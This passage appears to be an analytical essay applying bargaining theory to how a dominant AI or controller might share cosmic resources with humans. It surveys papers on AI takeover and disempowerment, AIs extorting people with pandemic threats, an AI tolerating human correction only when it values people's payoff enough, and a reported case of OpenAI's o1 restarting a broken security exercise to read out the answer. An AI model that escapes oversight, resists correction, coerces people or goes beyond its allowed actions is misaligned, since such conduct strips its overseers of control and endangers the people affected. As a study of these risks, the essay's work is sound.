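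Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which commitment matters a great deal. His subject is the idea that agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without any contact, on the grounds that similar agents are likely to make similar choices. He needs to decide what counts as no deal between them, and Nash's threats are one candidate. One player picks a row and the other a column, with the row player's payoff first:

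| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, they would play row 2 and column 2 and get 3 each. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If they bargained from there, they would agree on row 1 and column 1, which gives them 4 each.

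The column player can do better by threatening to play column 3. Carrying out the threat would lower the column player's payoff by only 1 point from the equilibrium, and the row player's by 6. The row player's best reply is still row 2, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). Measured from there, the Nash solution gives the row player a gain of 5.5 and the column player a gain of 2.75, for payoffs of 2.5 and 4.75. The players could get these by playing row 1 with column 2 three times out of four and with column 1 otherwise.

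The row player ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 they would have had without any bargaining or threats. Accepting this deal is still sensible if the alternative really is −3.

The same thing can happen in the 100-unit example. If punishment left the controller with 70 units and the others with 5, the gap would be 65 and the split 82.5 and 17.5. The others would then get less than the 20 units they would have kept under the original default. With the punishment that leaves the controller with 55 and the others with 5, the others would still get 25.

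Treutlein points out that the threat solution assumes players can commit to an action they would not want to take once the talks had failed. Column 3 is such an action because the column player would rather play column 2 and get 3. He suggests that the solution may not suit bargaining between humans, insofar as they can't credibly make such commitments. He also doubts that rational agents should give in to coercion.

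Commitment might be easier in a long relationship. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's reasoning to repeated games in which the parties can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. States and companies that share the solar system for centuries would be closer to the repeated case. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, developed a bargaining procedure for any number of players, but commitment to threats is a key feature of that procedure too. If AI systems can make verifiable commitments, as DiGiovanni suggests, a theory that fits human negotiators badly could fit AI systems better.

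### Patience and the right to make offers

Nash's conditions describe which agreement rational parties reach but not how they reach it. Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled the process. Two players take turns proposing how to divide something, with no last round. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, but the delay makes any deal worth a little less to both.

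Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both, and neither gets anything while the talks go on. If the proposer's share is x, the other player can refuse, become the proposer, and get x units one round later, worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to offer exactly 0.9x and keeps x = 100 − 0.9x, or about 52.6. The other player accepts 47.4 immediately. If waiting reduces the value by only 1% per round, the proposer gets 50.25. As offers come faster, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50–50, which is also Nash's solution.

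The more patient player gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, the players' shares are in inverse proportion to how fast each loses value by waiting. A controller that loses 1% a year, facing others who lose 3% a year, gets three quarters of whatever they are dividing. Only the ratio matters, so the split would be the same at 0.01% and 0.03%.

The tiny physical loss from delay that Ord calculated doesn't favour either side, because it shrinks the stock for both. Any difference in patience would have to come from something else. People who want to enjoy new resources in their own lifetimes can't wait a century, and a government facing an election may not be able to wait a year. An AI system that expects to run indefinitely could be far more patient than either.

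### Stalling, leaving and breaking down

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky (1986) used this kind of process to work out which payoffs belong in Nash's formula. If the parties settle because delay makes them worse off, the disagreement point is what they get while the talks continue. If they settle because they fear that something will end the talks against their will, it is what they would get after that breakdown. An outside option, which a party gets only by choosing to walk away, doesn't belong in the formula, and it affects the split only if it is better than what that party would get by staying.

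Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100 units and neither gets anything during the talks, so they would agree on 50 each. Now one side can leave for good and get 40. A threat to leave isn't credible, because 40 is less than 50, and the split stays the same. If that side could get 60 by leaving, it would refuse anything lower. The other side, which would have nothing if the talks ended, gives it exactly 60 and keeps 40. The results are quite different if the option is wrongly treated as a disagreement payoff:

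| One side can leave with | Split when the option is only a way out | Split when the option is the disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40 | 50, 50 | 70, 30 |
| 60 | 60, 40 | 80, 20 |

The same distinction applies to the controller's 60 units. If it can claim them only by walking out, and neither side receives anything during the talks, the controller gets 60 and the others get 40. The others' own option of 20 units makes no difference because they get more by staying. If instead the controller keeps building during the talks, and a permanent stalemate would be worth 60 units to it and 20 to the others, the split is 70 and 30. So the others would benefit from an agreement to freeze all expansion until the talks end, even if it bound both sides equally and still let the controller walk out.

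Threats to punish also don't help the controller if it can carry them out only by leaving. If leaving and punishing the others would give the controller 55, that threat could get it at most 55, so it would do better to threaten to leave peacefully for 60. Punishment does help if the talks might collapse without anyone choosing to end them, perhaps because of an accident or a change of government. The disagreement point is then the payoffs after the collapse, and a commitment to punish moves the split to 75 and 25 again.

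In a real negotiation, a controller might earn some income during a stalemate, be able to walk out, and face some risk of an unplanned war, all at once. It is then not obvious which payoff counts as its default, and the choice between the 60 and 70 units above depends on facts about the talks that a list of no-deal payoffs leaves out.

### When one side has all the bargaining power

Nash's formula can also describe parties who don't bargain equally well. Give the controller a weight a between 0 and 1, give the others 1 − a, and maximise

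(x − d₁)ᵃ (y − d₂)¹⁻ᵃ.

This drops the condition that the parties gain equally when the situation looks the same from both sides. In the 100-unit example, the controller gets its default plus a fraction a of the surplus. The weight a might come from patience, as in Rubinstein's model, where a controller that loses value a third as fast as the others has a weight of three quarters. Treutlein's model also allows weights, and Moore and colleagues use them to represent the sizes of the groups affected by a decision.

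A threat becomes more attractive as the weight rises. The table shows the controller's final share with and without the threat to give up 5 units to make the others lose 15.

| Controller's share of the surplus | No threat (defaults 60, 20) | Threat (defaults 55, 5) | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| ¼ | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| ½ | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| ¾ | 75 | 85 | +10 |
| 1 | 80 | 95 | +15 |

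In the last row, Nash's split is the same as the setter's, and the controller's own default no longer matters. This happens if only the controller can ever make offers, or if it can wait indefinitely while the others lose something from delay. With less than full power, the controller has to weigh its own loss, and with a weight below one quarter, this particular threat would leave it worse off.

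Bargaining power matters much less when the default wastes little. With defaults of 95 and 2, the controller's share rises only from 95 to 98 as its bargaining weight goes from 0 to 1.

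## The view that parties without leverage keep only their no-deal outcome

If the controller in the 100-unit example could secure 80 units without the others' agreement, there would be no surplus to bargain over. The others would get 20 units under both Nash's theory and a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A party that can't make the controller worse off has nothing to trade, so it gets only its no-deal outcome however well it negotiates.

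The basic claim is simple arithmetic, but the view becomes pessimistic when its defenders add that leverage over the controller will shrink as AI improves and that the weaker side's no-deal outcome will get worse too. In the most careful version, Mohseni assumes both trends and asks where they leave people who can't count on the stronger party's goodwill.

### How much leverage people would need

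Mohseni is responding to the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. The economics writer Noah Smith, for example, has argued that well-paid jobs could survive even if AI is better than humans at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. To see what mutual need can achieve by itself, Mohseni starts with an AI that doesn't care about people and gives them resources only when it gains by doing so.

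In his model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. Two numbers describe the leverage people have:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. The AI depends on people for the rest, 1 − θ.
- γ is the cost people can impose, the output the AI would lose in a conflict if talks failed, again as a fraction of its full output.

Without a deal, the AI gets θ − γ of its full output. With a deal that gives people a share x of the resources, it gets 1 − x. It therefore prefers the deal only if

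x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side is the largest share this AI would give up. Let x_h be the share people need to be as well off as at their no-interaction baseline, which Mohseni takes to be their situation before AI. If x_h is larger than the right-hand side, no deal the AI would accept can restore them to that baseline. If x_h is smaller, such a deal exists, unless keeping human workers and institutions going takes a larger share than the AI would give up.

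Before AI, people had all the resources but used them less productively. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. To bargain for that share, they need the AI to stand to lose more than a tenth of its output if talks fail, either because it depends on them or because they could damage it. The two losses can be combined, so 6% from dependence and 5% from damage would be enough. But if the AI needs people for only 2% of its output and they could destroy another 3%, it would never leave them more than 5%, half of what they need.

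A more capable AI isn't necessarily less dependent on humans. If its output grows a thousandfold and human help is still worth a tenth of it, that help is worth a thousand times as much as before. But people who can destroy 20% of an AI's output today could destroy only 2% after that output has grown tenfold, unless they also got better at destroying things.

When people control AI as a tool, θ measures how well the AI's owners would do without everyone else's work. Mohseni cites evidence that states that rely little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and AI owners who no longer needed workers might be in a similar position. Once people have no leverage, anything they get beyond their no-deal outcome depends on how much the stronger party cares about them, whether that party is a machine or a person.

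Enough leverage makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people the bare minimum that keeps them working, or their default if that is higher. This is true even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Suppose keeping people working takes 5% of the resources, they would lose half their old standard of living if talks failed, and resources are again ten times as productive as before. People get the 5%, which on the payoff curve that Mohseni uses leaves them with about 62% of what they had before AI.

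Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, a deal could have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he warns against reading them as probabilities.

None of this shows that people will lose their leverage. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent, since it might learn to do all the work people do and robots might take over the supply chain for computing, but he allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks an AI population able to survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans is plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen,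 and the two debate the point in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Even a self-sufficient AI could gain a lot from people, though. If it could survive alone but produced only half as much as it would with them, θ would be 0.5, and people would still have plenty of leverage.

### Suppliers the controller can replace

A controller might depend heavily on some input and still give its suppliers almost nothing in return. Suppose several identical groups could supply it. If one group asks for more than its default, another can offer to supply it for slightly less. They undercut each other until the winner gets exactly its default, the same as the losers. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI needs the input.

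Suppliers with different defaults do slightly better. If three countries could each supply the controller's chips, and their defaults are worth 4, 6 and 9 units, the country with 4 can get up to 6. If it asked for more, the country with 6 would take its place. An alliance that controlled the whole supply could hold out for more.

This is Mohseni's answer to the argument from comparative advantage, which Smith also makes. A person can be worth employing even if an AI is better at everything, because the AI's time has more valuable uses. But this argument shows only that people add something. To stay as well off as before, they must add more than the share of resources they need, and the AI must be unable to get the same help for less from someone else. People do benefit when AIs compete for the same human partners, because the AIs would raise their offers, at most to the full value of the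 help. But that value falls to zero as the AIs stop needing people, and copies of one model might not compete with each other.

Real leverage therefore belongs to whoever holds a chokepoint, an input that the controller can't get elsewhere. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of AI production is, from refined metals to finished models.

| Input | Who supplies it | Share |
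|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, a Dutch company | 100% |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | TSMC, a Taiwanese company | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | The largest of three firms | about 57% |
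| Use of leading AI models | The largest of about a dozen firms | 19% |

Developers of AI models get most of the attention but are among the easiest to replace. Suppliers of things few users have heard of have the strongest positions. The think tank Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands.

A chokepoint gives its owner power mainly through the threat to stop supplying. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely matters to the buyer, but a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it. China has already used this position by requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

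Such power may not last. Gallium occurs in ordinary aluminium ore, and China dominates because it built the refineries, so other countries could build their own. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues more generally that the power of a chokepoint depends on market share, inventories, and how long buyers need to switch or build new capacity. An AI that was very good at engineering might shorten that time considerably.

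A supplier with another customer is in a better position, even against a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because it does better if it refuses. In a newsletter, Forethought advises countries that have some influence over AI but don't lead its development, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI. It argues that they could insist on these terms only if they were willing to supply China instead.

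The owner of a chokepoint also doesn't have to share its benefits. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls everything the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI can do 92% of its work alone, even if the AI doesn't care about them. Everyone else starts to need the AI's care much earlier. But this gap depends on his assumption that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and loses more in a conflict. If they matched the 5% in both respects, they would need no care from an AI that could do half its work alone.

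### What the power to destroy is worth

A party that the controller doesn't need may still be able to damage it. Suppose that if the talks failed, the controller would take all 100 units, but the others could destroy 30 of them. The disagreement point is (70, 0) and the surplus is 30, so Nash's equal split gives the controller 85 units and the others 15. If the others couldn't destroy anything, the disagreement point would be (100, 0), and they would get nothing.

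The figure of 15 units comes from assuming that the others value every unit equally. People in Mohseni's model care less and less about each extra unit, which weakens them in bargaining, as it did in the square-root example. If resources are ten times as productive as before AI and both sides bargain equally well, the same threat gets them about 11 units, compared with the 10 they need to be as well off as before AI.

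The others gain nothing from the threat when they face a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because destroying the 30 units wouldn't give them anything. They would gain from it only if they committed, before the controller made its offer, to refusing anything below 29 units and then destroying the 30. The controller would then offer 29, because it would keep 71 units instead of 70.

The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his work on this kind of move. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realising in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

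The controller might also offer them something if it were unsure how they would react. Suppose they might refuse an offer of zero out of anger and destroy the 30 units, but would certainly accept an offer of 5. The controller does better by offering 5 if it thinks the chance of a refusal is more than one in six.

States already deter each other with threats of this kind, and Forethought suggests building one into the supply of chips. Countries that sell chips to the United States could demand kill switches that would let them destroy its data centres if it withdrew their access to AI. They would then keep some leverage after it stopped needing their chips. The United States would have to agree to the switches while it still needed the chips, and Forethought expects its allies' leverage to shrink the longer they wait.

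### Parties with nothing to withhold or destroy

Animals are the clearest case of a party with no leverage of its own. They can't make demands, and even those that people need can't organise to withhold anything. Horses and mules did most of the heavy work on American farms, and their owners gave them what they needed to keep working. Once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, their population fell by more than half. Mohseni uses their history as a warning about what happens to the weaker partner when the stronger one stops needing it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what people owe to creatures too weak to resist them.

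In one respect, future people are in an even weaker position than a horse, which can at least kick. People who don't exist yet can't do anything to a controller that is dividing up galaxies now, and it may have finished by the time they are born. If the controller still exists then, they may be able to bargain with it, but only from whatever default the earlier division left them.

States without advanced AI vary more in how much leverage they have. The policy analyst Anton Leicht counts 193 countries with no company developing frontier AI, and thinks they have very little economic or political leverage compared with countries that have one. His *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how little say they had when the American AI company Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a limited list of organisations in April 2026. The list included no firms or governments outside the United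 States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. Countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan have chokepoints to bargain with, but Leicht notes that many poorer countries have no strategically vital assets.

Parties without leverage can still benefit if somebody with leverage acts on their behalf. A bloc that wins 15 units by threatening to destroy 30 could spend some of those units on wildlife, or insist that the deal set some aside for later generations. What animals and future people get depends on how much their allies care about them and how strong those allies are.

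### A controller that leaves others alone

A party without leverage ends up with nothing only if its no-deal outcome is nothing. A controller that could get what it wanted without touching what others have might leave them alone, and they would keep what they had.

Mohseni accepts this, since people in his model keep everything they had before AI if δ, their loss when bargaining fails, is zero. He claims that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them has no reason to make them better off, whatever δ is, but that it makes them worse off only if δ is positive, for instance because it outbids them for land or energy.

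Leicht's essay describes a fairly comfortable version of being left behind. Countries without frontier AI would remain productive and keep growing richer and healthier at about the pace they have since the industrial revolution. They would fall behind only relative to the countries with the best AI, whose citizens might be travelling to the stars. But in Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

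Nobody owns a galaxy today, so a controller could leave everyone what they have now and still take almost all of the cosmic future. People with satiable wants might not mind much, but those whose wants are linear in resources would lose nearly all they could have hoped for.

Whether this leaves the others below their no-interaction baseline depends on how one defines that baseline. They have lost nothing compared with what they had before AI. But if the controller had never existed, they might eventually have reached many of those galaxies themselves. In the 100-unit example, they would have had 35 units without the controller, mostly from resources they hadn't yet reached. Mohseni's model compares people only with their situation before AI, so it doesn't count such losses.

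### Withholding what people haven't made yet

Mohseni measures leverage by what the AI would lose without people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, suggests that even people who can't fight back may keep some leverage as long as they produce something the AI wants. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then removes people's protections one by one.

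As long as governments can still punish theft, and would rather do so than put up with it, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If it becomes too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient superintelligence then takes less from them to keep that production.

Even if people have nowhere to go, a superintelligence has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep mining. Suppose it could either seize 100 tonnes of zinc at once, after which discouraged people would produce only 10 tonnes a year for it to take, or tax them 40 tonnes a year. Taxing them is better for it if it values next year's zinc more than two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

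In his hardest case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to steal, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves. There is then almost nothing to steal, and a superintelligence that wants more has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. People deliver it, because otherwise the superintelligence would take what little they had. If zinc bought this way is worth 10 to the superintelligence and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40%. If it is less patient than that, it leaves people alone at subsistence.

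Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it doesn't care about the future. He says people become worse off with each protection they lose. His payoffs don't quite support this, since people who sell their zinc on credit get their best possible payoff, while those who pay the tax make a loss.

Thompson also treats humanity as a single supplier. People don't need to coordinate to withhold production, because nobody wants to mine zinc that someone will steal, but they do need to coordinate to get a good price. If many groups offered to mine zinc in return for advance payment, they would undercut each other, as in Mohseni's chokepoint result, until the winning group got barely more than it would have by living at subsistence.

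A more serious problem is that people have leverage only if the superintelligence wants their work, and not just their land. Thompson argues that it might well leave mining to people even if it were better at it, because its computing power could be more valuable elsewhere. But a superintelligence with enough robots could take the land and mine the zinc itself. Refusing to work would then protect people no more than it would have protected horses once farmers had tractors. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly, saying that it would have little reason to steal and that people harmed by its activities might be able to pay it to do less damage.

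Thompson and Mohseni also judge outcomes by different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they are at least as well off as before AI. People who pay heavy taxes to a superintelligence for centuries would meet Thompson's standard but might not meet Mohseni's.

Neither paper addresses how much of the cosmic future people could get in exchange for their work. Suppose everything people could ever make is worth 2 of the 100 units to the controller, which is probably generous. Without a deal, the controller would have 98 units and the others none. An equal split of the surplus would give the others 1 unit, or about 200 million galaxies by Ord's count of those within reach.

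## The view that the powerful will share because sharing is cheap

The bargaining models mostly assume a controller that gives something away only to get something back. A real controller, whether a person or a machine, might care a little about everyone else, and that could be enough to make it share if meeting their wants takes only a small part of its resources.

### What sharing would cost

A controller that gave the whole Milky Way to everyone else would lose one of around 20 billion reachable galaxies, or 0.000000005 units in the 100-unit example. The Milky Way would be far more than enough for people with satiable wants. Forethought concludes that many moral views are so easy to satisfy that a small fraction of all resources could produce a near-best future by their standards.

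Forethought's split, which gives the Milky Way to common-sense ethics and every other galaxy to total utilitarianism, works equally well if the total utilitarians are in control, because they would still lose only one galaxy. Sharing is even easier if, for instance, one group values our solar system for itself and another doesn't care where its resources are.

Two groups can also use the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both. Suppose each group considers this society 90% as good as one built to its own design. Each would then get 90% of the value it could have had from controlling all the resources, whereas an equal split would give each half.

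These arrangements are trades, and people without leverage have nothing to trade. Their hope is that the controller becomes more generous as it grows richer. Forethought sets out an argument for this. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and the selfish ones can usually be satisfied with fewer resources. Someone with enough resources should therefore spend most of them on others, even if they care about others only slightly.

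Suppose a controller's nth solar system is worth 1/n as much to it as its first, and it values each solar system that goes to other people at a thousandth of its own first. It then keeps a thousand and gives away the rest. If it has a million, it gives away 99.9% of them, although it cares far more about itself than about anyone else.

### Wants that never run out

Forethought doubts that this argument would hold for most of the universe. It expects very rich people to spend most of their resources on whichever wants saturate slowest, and these needn't be altruistic. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, more shrines to their own image, or bigger galactic art installations than a rival has.

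Suppose the controller in the solar system example also likes owning solar systems for their own sake, and each one it owns adds a five-hundredth of the value of its first, no matter how many it already has. One more for itself is now always worth more to it than one more for other people. Instead of giving away everything beyond the first thousand, it keeps all the solar systems, however many there are.

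Forethought estimates that today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't raise the proportion people spend on altruism.

But 6% of the reachable galaxies would be 1.2 billion, far more than this view needs the powerful to share. Wants that saturate slowly are a much bigger problem for the hope that a controller would give away most of the universe than for the hope that it would give away a little. Even the controller that likes owning solar systems would hand over one of its million if that made everyone else comfortable and it valued their comfort more than about a five-hundredth as much as its first solar system. It is less clear that the gift would go to everyone else, since philanthropists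 choose their own causes.

The others' wants may change as well. Forethought suggests that if people bargained today, many might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich and had those goods, they might want more of something else without limit, and one galaxy would no longer come close to satisfying them.

When two groups want different things and both have linear wants, the controller can't give the others much without losing much itself. If it gives them 1 unit out of 100, they get only 1% of what they want, and the controller loses as much as they gain. Trade would help if one use of the resources could serve both groups, but Forethought thinks this is unlikely when each group's ideal use is very specific. In its example, Annie and Bob each want to devote resources to worshipping a different deity, while Claudia mostly cares about the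 environment. Annie's views are closer to Bob's, but she probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia, because no act of worship can serve both deities.

A linear view therefore gets roughly the share of resources it held before trading. Forethought also warns that a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of what trade achieves.

### An AI that has no reason to harm people

A controller might also leave people alone because it would gain nothing by harming them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that we should give AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they can pursue their goals by trade instead of deception or violence. When a critic objected that AIs might start a pandemic if they stood to gain from one, Barnett replied that in the near term, people still control most of the physical world and would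 retaliate. As people lose influence, Barnett argued, AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to.

Barnett compares this with how people today regard hunter-gatherers. You might have good reasons to oppose hunter-gatherers if they ran the world's major governments, but they don't, so they hardly ever get in your way.

Barnett acknowledges that people also kill many wild animals without meaning to, by clearing forests and building, though he doubts that AIs would treat people this way. He expects people to end up no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI will add so much to the economy, and says that even a fairly bad outcome could include a comfortable retirement. He admits that he hasn't fully defended this view.

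His critic replied that a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic in return for a large payment, and people would be better off paying. As AIs became stronger, people would have less to offer and less power to retaliate, so each new settlement could be worse than the last. In the end, the AIs might offer people only a painless death, which would still be better than a painful one. Barnett replied that the gains from AI would outweigh such losses, but they might not, because in Mohseni's model an economy can grow enormously while the weaker side's share of it falls to its default.

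The hunter-gatherer comparison also depends on AIs not wanting what people have. Barnett's argument shows that AIs would have little reason to fight humans as rivals, but AIs could still want people's land and energy.

### Cheapness is not a motive

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is $77, which he could easily afford to give you but probably won't.

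Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault gives money away. He argues that Arnault would spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but that being rich does very little to make him want to. The size of the Sun adds little even to the hopeful case, because an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it with one planet's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts could keep everyone alive, which is a small part of the sunlight that already falls on the Earth. Having a whole galaxy's sunlight would not give an AI a reason to keep people alive if it didn't care about them.

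This argument responds to people who think that unaligned AIs (AIs that don't share human goals) would leave the Earth alone because space is so big, but it doesn't address the claim that whoever is in control would care at least slightly. People spend money on endangered species they have no use for, and if an AI spent a similar fraction of its resources on people, that could be enough to keep them alive. But the giver decides what to give. Jeff Bezos raised the engines of the Apollo 11 rocket from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian, though most people may have preferred a different gift.

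Yudkowsky also doubts that powerful AIs would be satisfied with a modest amount of resources. He argues that AI companies train their models to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence, and that a company that built an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't lazy. His main example is OpenAI's o1, which was given a security exercise where the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the software itself and read out the answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence at a task, but a persistent AI could still be satisfied with a modest amount of resources.

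### How much the controller would have to care

Mohseni calculates how much an AI that doesn't need people would have to care about them. In his model, the AI puts a weight α between 0 and 1 on people's payoff and the remaining 1 − α on its own output. Suppose the AI gets 100 units of output from the full stock of resources, and people need a tenth of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI. Leaving them that tenth costs the AI 10 units of output. It raises people's payoff from 0 to about 0.63, which is the value Mohseni's payoff curve gives to life before AI. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

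0.63α > 10(1 − α),

so α has to be more than about 0.94. In general, if κ is the AI's output from the full stock, x_h is the share people need and b_H is their payoff before AI, the weight has to be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

This minimum holds for any way of bargaining. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs a weight of about 0.96, because with a lower weight it would stop giving before people regained their old standard of living.

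| AI's output from all resources | Share people need | Minimum weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.94 |

The minimum weight of 0.94 depends on the units used to measure output, so it doesn't show that the AI would have to be almost entirely devoted to people. If we counted the same output in hundreds, the AI would produce 1 instead of 100 and the minimum weight would be 0.14, but the AI's preferences and choices would be exactly the same. Mohseni therefore doesn't attach much meaning to any particular number, and claims only that, in any fixed units, the required weight approaches 1 as AI becomes more capable.

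Even that claim assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value it gets from an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to what people get from one. If the AI could instead fully achieve its goal with half the resources, it would lose nothing by leaving people a tenth, and any weight above zero would be enough. The required weight also stops rising if people learn to live on less as quickly as AI learns to do more, as the last row of the table shows. Mohseni doubts that people could keep this up forever, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy they need only up to a point.

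If the controller's wants are linear, the size of the universe makes no difference to whether it will share, even though one galaxy in 20 billion, far less than a tenth of the cosmic future, would be plenty for people. Suppose the stock of resources becomes a billion times larger and people need the same amount as before. The share they need falls by a factor of a billion, but the AI's output from the whole stock rises by the same factor. Sparing people still means giving up 10 units of output, so the AI still needs a weight of 0.94. Such a controller will share if it cares more about people than about whatever it could make from the resources they use. If a controller's wants are satiable, a larger universe does make it more likely to share.

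Competition among AIs could also make generosity harder to keep up. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. If generous AIs leave people a tenth of their resources, selfish ones spread unless they can expect to lose at least a tenth of theirs in penalties. If a monitor catches selfish AIs 20% of the time and takes 40% of what they have, they lose only 8% on average, so they would take over. Generous AIs that gave up only one part in 20 billion would need hardly any protection. A single controller with no competitors wouldn't face this problem.

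### A comfortable life or a say in the future

Even if the powerful do share, people may get only comfortable lives. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a likely result of current AI development is that people survive and live very well on a tiny share of the universe, while AIs keep the rest for good. Nesov assumes that AIs will care slightly about people, perhaps because they learned from human writing. He compares this to how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us wouldn't let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

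Nesov nevertheless regards this as an enormous loss. By an older estimate than Ord's, people might be able to settle about 4 billion galaxies, and they would get hardly any of them. Technology cannot get unlimited computation out of a fixed amount of matter, so people could never grow to match the most powerful AIs. Once the stars have burned out, a civilisation with less matter would also have to shrink or end sooner. Nesov argues that people could do much better by delaying advanced AI, even for a thousand years, since they would lose so little by waiting on a cosmic timescale.

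The amount AIs care about people has to fall within a narrow range for this outcome. One commenter points out that if AIs cared slightly less, people would die out, and if they cared slightly more, people would have some real power. AIs could also find that saving humanity takes the fewest resources if they don't save the people now alive. In reply to another comment, Nesov allows that an AI in a hurry to use the Earth's resources might let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve humanity's future without the comfortable retirement Barnett has in mind.

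Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who only wanted to consume. But people may also want control, by which he means the ability to correct the AI, and they might use it to stop even an AI with limited goals from achieving them. The better people are at overseeing an AI, the more it has to care about them to accept oversight. Suppose people care equally about consumption and control, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal almost completely. If people with full control would correct the AI half the time, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would let them have that control only if it put a weight of at least 0.5 on their payoff. If they would correct it every time, the weight would have to be at least two thirds.

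### What AI companies have promised

If sharing is cheap, companies that might one day control the most capable AI could commit to it now. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate a large part of their profits if those profits ever reached an extraordinary size, such as a substantial fraction of world output. A company would expect to lose little by making the promise, since profits on that scale seemed unlikely.

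Anthropic has made a more concrete promise. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), it has promised at least 5% of the company to a fund for the public's benefit, and its founders say they will give away four fifths of their fortunes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) relays a report that the sale could value the company at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, the fund's shares would be worth about $100 billion, twice what Forethought estimates all billionaires give away in a year.

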